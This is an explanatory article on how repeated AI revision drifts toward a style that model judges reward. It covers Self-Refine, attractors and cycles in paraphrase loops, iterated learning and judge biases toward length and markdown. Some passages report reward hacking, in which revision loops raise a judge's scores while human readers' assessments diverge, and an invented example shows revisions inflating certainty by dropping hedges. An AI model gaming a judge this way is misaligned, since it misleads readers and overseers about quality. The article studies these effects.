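# How repeated AI revision pushes text toward the style that judges reward

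## Revision loops, judges and the worry about style

In a revision loop, a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) repeatedly rewrites a text, each time starting from the previous result. Each rewrite is a round, and the model doing the rewriting is the reviser. Many loops add a judge, a model that scores each draft or picks the better of two, sometimes with written comments. Researchers have run such loops on college application essays, literary translations, chat replies and computer code.

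People also run revision loops by hand when they ask a chatbot to improve a paragraph and then ask again. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that writing is one of the three most common topics of ChatGPT conversations and the most common at work. In WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, about one query in ten is a request for some kind of refinement (Lee, Kim et al., *RefineBench*, 2025).

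Text that has gone through several rounds of AI revision often has a recognisable style. It is smooth, long and confident in tone, and it uses phrases that are far more common in model writing than in human writing. The worry is that if judges reward these traits, a revision loop can push almost any text toward them, and the score will rise whether or not the text serves its readers better.

### One round, with and without a judge

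*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of one round of revision. A person mentions an interest in playing table tennis. The model drafts a friendly but empty reply, saying that it sounds like fun and must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The judge then rates the draft on ten qualities, giving up to three points and a short reason for each. The draft gets full marks for being safe, fluent, relevant and consistent, but only one point each for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific. Its total across all ten qualities is 20 out of 30. The reviser uses these comments to write a new reply, which asks whether the person has tried the sport and recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube.

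The new reply is more useful. It is also longer, at 46 words compared with the draft's 26, and brevity is not one of the ten qualities.

A loop that uses scores, choices or comments in this way is judged revision. A loop without them is neutral rewriting, in which the reviser gets the same instruction every time and no feedback on its last attempt. "Neutral" is relative, since an instruction to improve a text already favors some changes over others. If a style appears under neutral rewriting, the reviser can produce it without a judge, so the judge may not be to blame for it. Only a comparison of the two kinds of loop can show what the judge adds.

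Feedback does not always add much. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their own literary translations, either on a plain request for a better version or after first listing the draft's errors. Professional evaluators scored the output of four of the models, and all four improved more overall with the plain request. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V3 (7.8 points against 1.7) and negligible for GPT-5.2 (5.6 against 5.5).

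### Self-Refine and its results

Judged revision in which one model plays both parts, reviser and judge, is self-refinement. The method in its familiar form goes back to Madaan and colleagues, who needed no extra training for it, only three prompts: one for the first draft, one for feedback and one for refinement. The two repeating steps look like this:

feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

refine: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

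Here M is the model, x the task, yₜ the draft after t rounds and fbₜ the feedback on that draft. Each p is a prompt containing a few examples, and the double bar joins texts end to end. The refine step therefore receives all the drafts and feedback so far. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, four at most, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

The prompts asked for feedback that named a concrete phrase and a concrete change, and this specificity made a large difference on some tasks. In sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a favourable review as a hostile one or the reverse, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. On making code run faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

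Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the same models' first attempts. GPT-4's preference rate in dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on school mathematics problems barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Automatic measures scored mathematics, code speed and constrained generation (writing a sentence that must include up to 30 given concepts). For dialogue, sentiment reversal and acronym writing, a GPT model picked the better of two outputs, and the researchers checked its choices with their own blind comparisons.

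In the check of 100 dialogues with GPT-4, human readers preferred the revised reply 54 times and the original 16 times, and called the rest equal. Not all the large gains depend on taste, since GPT-4's coverage of the required concepts in constrained generation rose from 15% to 45%. But the dialogue result is partly circular. The loop scored its drafts on the ten qualities and kept the revised draft with the highest total, and then both the human readers and the model that compared the outputs used the same ten qualities. Madaan and colleagues observed that the revised replies were "generally more elaborate", and brevity was not one of the ten qualities.

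Most of the improvement came early. Madaan and colleagues followed three tasks round by round, averaging over the three models:

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Code optimisation got nearly three quarters of its gain in the first round, while sentiment reversal improved most in the second. Acronym scores did not rise steadily. One acronym went from 11 out of 25 to 17, down to 12 and up to 17 again, because a change that made it easier to spell or pronounce could be lost in the next round. The loop therefore returned the draft with the highest score, which is sensible if the score can be trusted.

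These models date from 2022 and 2023, and unaided self-refinement has done less well in later tests. Lee and colleagues gave 34 newer models 1,000 hard problems, from law essays to mathematics, and marked the answers against checklists. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the checklist items an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluator marked the new answers against the same items the prompt had listed. Still, the results show that the models could make a change far more reliably than they could work out which change to make.

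The finding that gains flatten early has held up better. In the study by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 revised translations one sentence at a time. A model judge scored the revisions 1.3 points above the first version after one round, 2.3 after two, 1.8 after three and 2.0 after four.

### Why models do the judging

A revision loop needs a verdict on every draft, and human judges are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using language models instead. They described three kinds of model judge: one that compares two answers, one that grades a single answer, and one that grades with a reference solution. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also gave reasons, which are useful in a revision loop because a score alone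 doesn't show the reviser what to change. The same study found biases in the judges, including a preference for long answers.

Researchers quickly adopted model judges as a substitute for human ones. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a model judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. By then, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a model judge against human judgments.

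Researchers in the field still use human readers to evaluate text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted papers on long-form generation at ACL, one of the field's main conferences. The number with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 192 of 289 papers in 2023 to 351 of 806 in 2025, but the share fell from about two thirds to 44%.

A judge that agrees with people four times in five may be adequate for ranking chatbots, but a revision loop needs a more reliable one. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on answers that nobody had revised to suit the judge, whereas a loop revises text to suit the judge in every round. Where the judge's scores don't match readers' needs, the loop can raise the scores without making the text more useful to readers.

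This problem is generally called reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal leads to poor results on the goal itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it so that the risk exists whenever the stand-in and the true goal rank some pair of options in opposite orders. For instance, if a household robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

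Researchers have mostly studied reward hacking in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model's internal parameters to earn more reward. A revision loop leaves those parameters unchanged but still optimises drafts against an imperfect judge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that this is enough to cause reward hacking. In their essay-editing experiment with GPT-3.5, the judge's scores diverged from those of human readers.

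### Four features in a small text

Length, polish, confident tone and stock phrasing usually arrive together, which makes them hard to tell apart. The three drafts below are invented, and no model produced them. Suppose a city employee writes:

> The new bus lane seems to have cut the trip downtown by about four minutes. We only timed it for two weeks, so it could be the weather.

After one round:

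> The new bus lane appears to have cut travel time to downtown by about four minutes. The results are encouraging, but the measurements cover only two weeks.

After two:

> The new bus lane has significantly reduced travel times to downtown, saving commuters four valuable minutes on every trip. These results underscore the vital role that dedicated transit infrastructure plays in building a more efficient, connected and sustainable city for everyone.

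The text grew from 28 words to 33 and then 41 but gained no facts. The wording became more polished, with "cut the trip" changed to "reduced travel time" and the chatty second sentence made formal. The added confidence is harder to notice. "Seems to have" became "appears to have", which is harmless, but then became "has". The first round dropped the weather and the second dropped the two-week limit, while "about four minutes" became four minutes on every trip. This is certainty inflation, in which a rewrite states a claim more confidently than its source did. The closing sentence is stock phrasing that could end a press release about a library or a bridge with one noun changed.

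Whether these revisions improve the text depends on who will read it. A change is a genuine gain if it makes the text serve its intended readers and purpose better, however the judge in the loop scores it. The revisions removed the two facts that a council deciding whether to build more bus lanes would most need. In a leaflet for passengers, though, the smoother opening of the first revision might be worth having. A judge told to reward fluency and engagement could easily rank the last draft first, but one that checked each claim against the original should not.

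### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that AI revision makes everything sound the same can mean several different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

One claim is that a text changes less and less with each round of revision. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) tests this by measuring the distance between successive versions, Δₜ = d(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁), and reports that the average distance shrinks sharply, roughly exponentially. A loop may stop because the text is as good as it can be or because the model has run out of changes it would make, and it is easy to mistake the second for the first. On the mathematics problems in *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, even though about a quarter of its first answers were wrong.

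Homogenization means that different texts become more alike, so data on a single text cannot establish it. The bus-lane memo and a letter of condolence could each stop changing after three rounds and still be as different from each other as they were at the start. Two texts may also converge on the same few phrases without either one settling, because the reviser keeps rearranging those phrases indefinitely.

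The claim that scores rise without a real improvement in the text is about the judge, so it doesn't apply to neutral rewriting, which has no score. Testing it requires an outside judge, a person or model that neither steers the loop nor sees its history. A change in style is not enough evidence, because readers may prefer the new style. In the study by Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's translations had drifted in style by the fourth round of revision, yet professional translators who compared them with the first versions preferred the revisions for fluency 76.5% of the time and the originals 2%.

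## Where repeated rewriting settles when no one is scoring

Researchers have run neutral rewriting for up to 500 rounds and found drift in most of the loops. With no judge involved, that drift comes from the reviser and its instruction. Some texts eventually stop changing, though this is less common than drift. Others alternate between two wordings or keep turning into new sentences until the experiment ends.

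### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

The vocabulary for these outcomes comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule applies over and over. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, write a paraphrasing loop as

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

where Tₙ is the text after n rounds and P is the model's rewriting step. A fixed point is a text that P returns unchanged, so that P(T) = T. A cycle is a closed loop of texts. In a two-step cycle, P turns text A into text B and text B back into text A. An attractor is a value or region, which may be a single text or a cycle, toward which the loop moves from many starting points.

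If you enter any number into a calculator set to radians and press the cosine key repeatedly, the display approaches 0.739, which is an attractor. A program that only corrects spelling has a huge number of fixed points, because it leaves every correctly spelled text unchanged, but it does not pull those texts toward one another.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable words more often, so the same text can produce a different rewrite on each attempt. Repeated rewriting may then never reach a fixed point, but it can still stay within a range of similar texts.

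### Estimating an attractor

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) borrows its design from the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. The study used 20 human-written texts, chosen to vary widely in length and tone, and six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from Mistral. Each model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Only the rephrasing task is revision in the ordinary sense.

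The researchers ran every combination five times, for 50 rounds each time. That produced 1,800 chains (a chain is one run of a loop from one starting text) and 90,000 rewrites. Software then measured four properties of each text: toxicity, positivity, length in characters, and reading difficulty, which it estimated from sentence length and the share of hard words. None of these measurements went back into the loop.

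To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues plotted the value of a property after 50 rounds against its value in the starting text and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s measures how much of the original difference between texts survives. With a slope of 1, a text that starts 500 characters longer than another ends 500 characters longer. With a slope of 0, the starting length does not affect the predicted final length.

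Now suppose that the final text goes through another 50 rounds and the same line still holds. There is one value, L, that the line leaves unchanged. It satisfies L = I + sL, which gives

L = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting L from both sides of the fitted line's equation gives final − L = s × (initial − L). Each 50-round chain therefore multiplies a text's distance from L by s, and k chains multiply it by sᵏ. If s lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks toward zero as k grows. Perez and colleagues call L the position of the attractor and 1 − s its strength.

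For example, if the property is length, with invented values I = 800 and s = 0.2, the position is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 characters and the strength is 0.8.

| | Start | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 200 | 840 | 968 |
| Long text | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,080 |
| Gap between them | 2,800 | 560 | 112 |

The short text grows and the long one shrinks. The researchers extrapolated everything past round 50. To check this method, they estimated positions from the first ten rounds alone, compared them by eye with the texts after 50 rounds, and judged that it worked.

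Strength measures how far the starting differences disappear on average, but not how widely the final texts scatter. A model that ignored its input and wrote something of random length each time would therefore have a slope near zero and a strength near one. A straight line also gives only one position, but the positivity scores of texts from both Llama 3 models ended in two separate clusters.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Any slope between −1 and 1 meets it, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". Other experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly dropped to almost nothing.

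Repeated rewriting made texts shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. This counts against the idea that rewriting always lengthens a text, at least when no judge is involved.

A single round was often a poor guide to later ones. Under the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's in the first round, but by the ninth round the Llama model's texts were much less toxic.

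Repeated rewriting had a similar effect with a newer model and a different instruction. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 rounds of Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated the chain 100 times. In each round, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The article shrank to about 50 words and kept about nine of the 26 details they tracked, such as names, figures, quotations and hedges. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 rounds, and the number of surviving details hardly changed after that.

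An instruction to pass on the important parts invites cutting, so the shrinkage is weak evidence of what plain rewriting does. But Ghafouri and Ferrara also started from ten versions of one passage, and the spread in how certain those texts sounded fell by 87.5%. This is homogenization, since the texts became more alike, though only in one property and among texts that already shared a topic.

### Paraphrases that alternate

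Wang and colleagues found that when models paraphrased a text 15 times in a row, most chains of paraphrases ended up alternating between two groups of similar wordings. They had expected the models to keep producing new wordings. The test used 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh version, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" against a bare majority. In the eighth it "acts as a protection", and in the ninth it serves as a safeguard again.

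To measure this, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They divided it by text length, so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

In English, GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and the larger Llama 3 model 0.60, where a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone can't establish a cycle. Texts from even-numbered rounds resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd-numbered rounds, which is better evidence of a cycle.

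Wang and colleagues say the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. A model told to paraphrase should not return the same text, and the previous wording is an easy alternative. One of their experiments supports this. When the model could see the previous version as well as the current one, and had to write something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

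Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.87 for translating a text into another language and back, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.65 for making informal writing formal.

The researchers then tried to break the cycle. The alternation persisted when they switched at random among four paraphrasing prompts, and also when they rotated among four models from three developers. Over the rounds of model rotation, the other models' paraphrases became increasingly predictable to the smaller Llama 3 model, which suggests that the models tend toward some of the same wording. Raising the temperature moved successive versions further apart, but they still alternated, and at higher settings the output turned into nonsense.

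Stronger interventions weakened the pattern without removing it. Requiring more grammatical variety in the prompt lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The models apparently undid vocabulary changes more easily than structural ones.

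The design probably strengthened the cycles, because in each round the model produced ten candidate paraphrases and the loop kept the most probable one. No judge rated their quality, but the selection still favored familiar wordings. Keeping less probable candidates weakened the cycles but preserved the meaning somewhat less well. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### GPT-5.5 and the abstracts

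The best recent evidence that texts can stop changing comes from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* In that experiment, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, for ten rounds each. The measure was again edit distance, this time between each version and the next:

Δₜ = EditDistance(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁) / max(|Vₜ|, |Vₜ₊₁|, 1)

The vertical bars stand for length, and the 1 only prevents division by zero. An abstract reached an exact fixed point when a round left every character unchanged. It reached an approximate fixed point when the edit distance stayed below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3% for two rounds in a row.

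| Abstracts | Temperature | Reached an exact fixed point | Average rounds to exact | Average rounds to approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025 | default | 94% | 4.66 | 2.42 |
| 50 from 2025 | zero | 100% | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| 15 from 2020 | zero | 100% | 3.00 | 1.67 |

Every abstract reached an approximate fixed point. At the default temperature, the average edit followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ A·e^(−kt) + c

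with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070. In words, the part of the edit above a small floor shrinks by about 60% each round. The curve puts the first edit at about 0.066, the next at 0.030 and the one after that at 0.016. The floor, c, represents punctuation and small changes of phrase that continue indefinitely. The fit is very close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit ten averaged points closely if they fall fast and then level off. It is a good summary of the data and weak evidence for an exponential law.

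Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point did not always stay there. At temperature zero, all 50 abstracts had at least one round with no change, yet 8% of them changed again in the last round. A strictly deterministic rule that left a text unchanged once would always leave it unchanged, so some randomness must remain even at this setting.

The abstracts also needed very little change. At temperature zero, the first edit averaged 0.059, or about six characters in every hundred, which is only three times the threshold for having practically stopped. The 2020 abstracts, which predate ChatGPT, needed a slightly larger first edit of 0.076. The prompt also encouraged stopping, with instructions for GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and synonym swaps.

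That instruction may explain why these texts stopped changing while the ones in the study by Wang and colleagues alternated. It let the editor leave a good sentence alone, whereas a model that has to paraphrase must change something. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiment shows that abstracts settle under repeated revision, and a Gemini judge liked the settled versions, but the experiment doesn't show that different abstracts became alike. It measured only the distance between successive versions of the same abstract. The fitted edits over ten rounds add up to about 0.17, so on average the revisions changed at most about a sixth of the characters. Changes that small can't turn two abstracts on unrelated topics into near copies of each other, although both could pick up the same turns of phrase.

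### Loops that keep finding new sentences

Randomness considerably changes the outcome of repeated rewriting. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase the opening sentences of 450 documents (book texts, film scripts and BBC news stories). They treated each sentence as one state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A revision loop fits this description if the reviser sees only the latest draft.

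With greedy decoding, the chains typically fell into fixed points or short cycles within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

With random sampling, the chains took much longer to start repeating themselves. In the longest test, GPT-4o-mini rephrased each sentence 500 times at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the source of the text, the average chain had produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 104 to 163 after 500. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence that was new to that chain. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three wordings or fewer.

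Most of these chains, though, kept returning to a core of around ten sentences. The researchers estimated that all other sentences together made up between 26% and 38% of the long-run total.

The finding conflicts with the two-step cycles less than it first appears to. Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as the same only if every character matched, so changing a comma made a new sentence. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, and their loop also kept the most probable of ten candidates. A chain could therefore alternate between two groups of similar wordings and still produce a new string in most rounds.

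Whole paragraphs almost never repeated exactly within 50 rounds, because every sentence would have to repeat at once, but individual sentences within them did repeat. Longer starting sentences tended to produce more distinct rewrites, with a correlation of up to 0.64. Most of these results come from 2024 models, but Geng and colleagues also alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some sentences still repeated.

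The same study explains why repeated rewriting can either raise or lower diversity. Let X be a probability distribution over sentences. Its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ X(s) log X(s)

is zero when one sentence has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. A loop that starts from a single sentence starts at zero, so random rewriting can only add variety. A loop that starts from a thousand different sentences can lose variety if the reviser sends many of them to the same few wordings. Entropy is certain not to fall only if the rewriting step is "doubly stochastic", which means that the probabilities of arriving at any given sentence, added up over all possible previous sentences, come to exactly one. A reviser with favorite wordings breaks this condition, because those wordings receive more than their share.

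There is a firmer result about pairs of texts. Suppose that two starting distributions, X and Y, pass through the same rewriting step P. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. Rewriting can never make the origin of a text easier to identify. It can leave the origin as clear as before, however. The difference disappears completely only under further conditions, one of which is that all texts eventually drain into a single set of sentences that the chain never leaves. An instruction to preserve meaning works against this, since a model that obeys it perfectly never turns a bus-lane memo into a letter of condolence.

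This kind of drift also appears in computer code. Systems that evolve programs usually have a model propose changes and then keep the best results. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the selection step and accepted every valid change, for 300 changes in a row. Their main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, and short cycles were common.

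The researchers also ran a conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. This method showed no comparable convergence in the same small programming language, so the language cannot be the whole explanation. Something about how the model makes changes narrowed the results, even though no judge was rewarding it.

A text can also keep losing accuracy as it is rewritten. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate documents out of English and back 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. On news articles, the same model lost factual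 accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and more restrictive prompts slowed the damage. These models were also from 2024 or earlier, and they were small.

The instruction can change the kind of behavior as well as its strength. According to earlier work summarized in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), repeated paraphrasing may make texts more similar in meaning, while repeated negation may make them less similar.

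### What a model expects

An attractor describes where texts end up but doesn't explain why. According to a theory from the study of language evolution, the texts come to reflect, after enough rounds of rewriting, the biases the model had before it read anything.

The theory concerns iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the previous one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed a chain of idealized learners who all start with the same prior, p(h), a probability for each possible language h before hearing any of it. A learner hears some utterances d and picks a language at random, with probability

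p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

The learner then produces new utterances from that language for the next person in the chain.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the languages in such a chain end up distributed according to the prior, whatever the first learner heard. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that the current language already follows the prior. The utterances it produces then have overall probability p(d), and the next learner ends up with language h with probability

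Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible utterances. One more round leaves the prior unchanged. If every language can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't move in a rigid rhythm, no other distribution has this property, and the chain approaches it from any start.

Experiments with people have given similar results. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, participants were producing a rising straight line, regardless of the relationship the chain started with.

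The theory also shows how a small preference can have a large effect. Griffiths and Kalish work out the case of two languages, and the same formula applies to any feature with two states. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviser makes a plain sentence formal with probability 0.10 in each round and makes a formal sentence plain with probability 0.02. The long-run share of formal sentences is

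0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%

The gap between the current share of formal sentences and the long-run share shrinks by 12% per round. If every sentence starts out plain, 10% are formal after the first round and about 60% after ten. A reader who checked only the first round might not notice anything unusual.

If learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking one at random, the outcome depends on how much each learner hears as well as on the prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* notes that such chains may amplify biases that were weak at first. The mathematical study *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* likewise found that transmission turned weak individual biases into strong universal patterns. A language model at low temperature is closer to a learner who always chooses the most probable option, so repeated rewriting may exaggerate a mild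 stylistic preference. The final text would then be a poor guide to how strong that preference is in a single rewrite.

Researchers have used the theory to measure the expectations built into language models. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) used chains of sentences to study BERT, an early language model. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used numerical predictions from GPT-4. They gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, continuing for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. The answers settled after about two rounds, and their distribution resembled the one earlier researchers had found in people.

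Zhu and Griffiths assume that a model answering a prompt behaves roughly like one of the idealized learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) describes a case in which this assumption would lead to a false conclusion. In a coin-flipping version of the task, the prompt gives the number of heads in ten flips, and the model predicts the number in a hundred. A computer then simulates ten new flips using the predicted probability of heads. GPT-4's answers had clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as they would for a learner that expects most coins to be extremely biased.

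But a model might have no beliefs about coins and just generate each new set of ten flips using the proportion of heads it has just seen. If every chain starts with three heads out of ten, the average proportion across many chains stays at 0.3, but chance moves each chain up and down until it reaches zero or ten heads, where it stays. Seven chains in ten therefore end with all tails and three in ten with all heads. The procedure creates these extreme results, but a researcher could easily mistake them for the model's prior.

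Cui and Yu propose testing whether a chain reveals a prior by changing its starting value. If it does, the final distribution should stay the same. GPT-4o-mini failed on the coin task, where its results depended on the starting value in the way the proportion-repeating model predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with answers centered on one half. On the lifespan task every model they tried passed, including GPT-4o-mini, so the same model can look like an idealized learner in one task and not in another. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

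The slope in the telephone-game experiments amounts to the same test for text. A slope near zero means that the starting text no longer affects the average result, as the prior reading requires. Attraction was weakest for rephrasing, so more of the differences between starting texts survived 50 rounds. The prior reading therefore suits open-ended writing better than careful revision, where the source text still affects the result.

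Perez and colleagues chose their own definition of an attractor partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. One of their findings also makes it harder to assign each model a single prior. The attractor for positivity was higher when models continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it. One can reasonably treat the prior as dependent on the instruction, but then a chain shows a model's prior only under that instruction, and a different prompt could move the same text toward a different attractor.

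Training also affects where the text settles. Perez and colleagues compared two base models, trained only to predict text, with their "instruct" versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests. The instruct versions moved texts toward shorter lengths and harder reading levels. Developers commonly use people's ratings of answers in this further training, so a model that revises without a judge may still favor what earlier raters preferred.

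## Which features of style judges reward

Adding a judge to a revision loop brings in the judge's own preferences. Researchers can measure these preferences without running the loop, by showing the judge two versions of a text and recording which one it picks. It is hard to write two versions that differ in only one feature. Long answers, for example, often contain more information than short ones, so a judge that usually picks the longer answer may be rewarding either the length or the information.

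### Changing one feature at a time

A feature of style is an evaluator-favoured feature if adding more of it, while leaving the content alone, raises the judge's score. In symbols,

average of [J(x, y′) − J(x, y)] > 0

where J is the judge's score, x the task, y a text, and y′ a text with the same content and more of the feature. The average runs over many such pairs. For a judge that gives no scores and only picks between texts, the condition is that it picks y′ more often than y.

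The definition applies to one judge at a time, and the judge's prompt counts as part of the judge. Such a preference may be sensible, since people may also find a list easier to read than a paragraph. A study therefore needs human verdicts on the same pairs to tell a sensible preference from a bias.

The usual test uses matched pairs. Researchers take an answer, change only one feature and see whether that changes the verdict. They should also show each pair in both orders, because some judges tend to pick whichever text comes first.

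It is hard to change a memo's length while keeping everything else the same. Suppose the city employee adds this sentence to the bus-lane memo: "It is worth bearing in mind that these findings are preliminary." The memo is now longer but no more informative, so a judge that prefers it to the original is rewarding length. If the employee instead adds "We timed 40 weekday trips, and it rained during half of them," the memo grows by about as much, but the council learns something it needs. A judge that prefers this version to the original might be rewarding the length or the information. Many real additions fall in between, such as an example that states no new fact but helps a reader understand one already stated.

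Changing a text's style can also change its content, even in researchers' own illustrations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length with a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise and a 41-word version of it. Most of the extra words are padding, but the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and uses more jargon. The problem is worse in tests of whether judges penalise hedging, because deleting "seems to" changes what a sentence claims.

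### Markdown and length, judge by judge

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges using matched pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. One set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Another set paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with longer ones, averaging 178, that were supposed to elaborate without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie.

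For each judge and feature, Soumik computed a signed bias score:

b = P(judge picks the target) − P(judge picks the other text)

The target is the markdown version in one test and the longer version in the other. A judge that always picks the target scores +1, and one that always picks the other version scores −1. If a judge picks markdown in 35 of 50 pairs, picks prose in 10 and declares 5 ties, its score is 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50.

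The last column of the table comes from a control test in which the longer answer really was better. Soumik took 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each off at roughly 40% of its length.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Picked the full answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
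| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The order of the answers made almost no difference. When both answers were identical, no judge's score for preferring one position exceeded 0.04 in either direction. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so all five judges are old by now.

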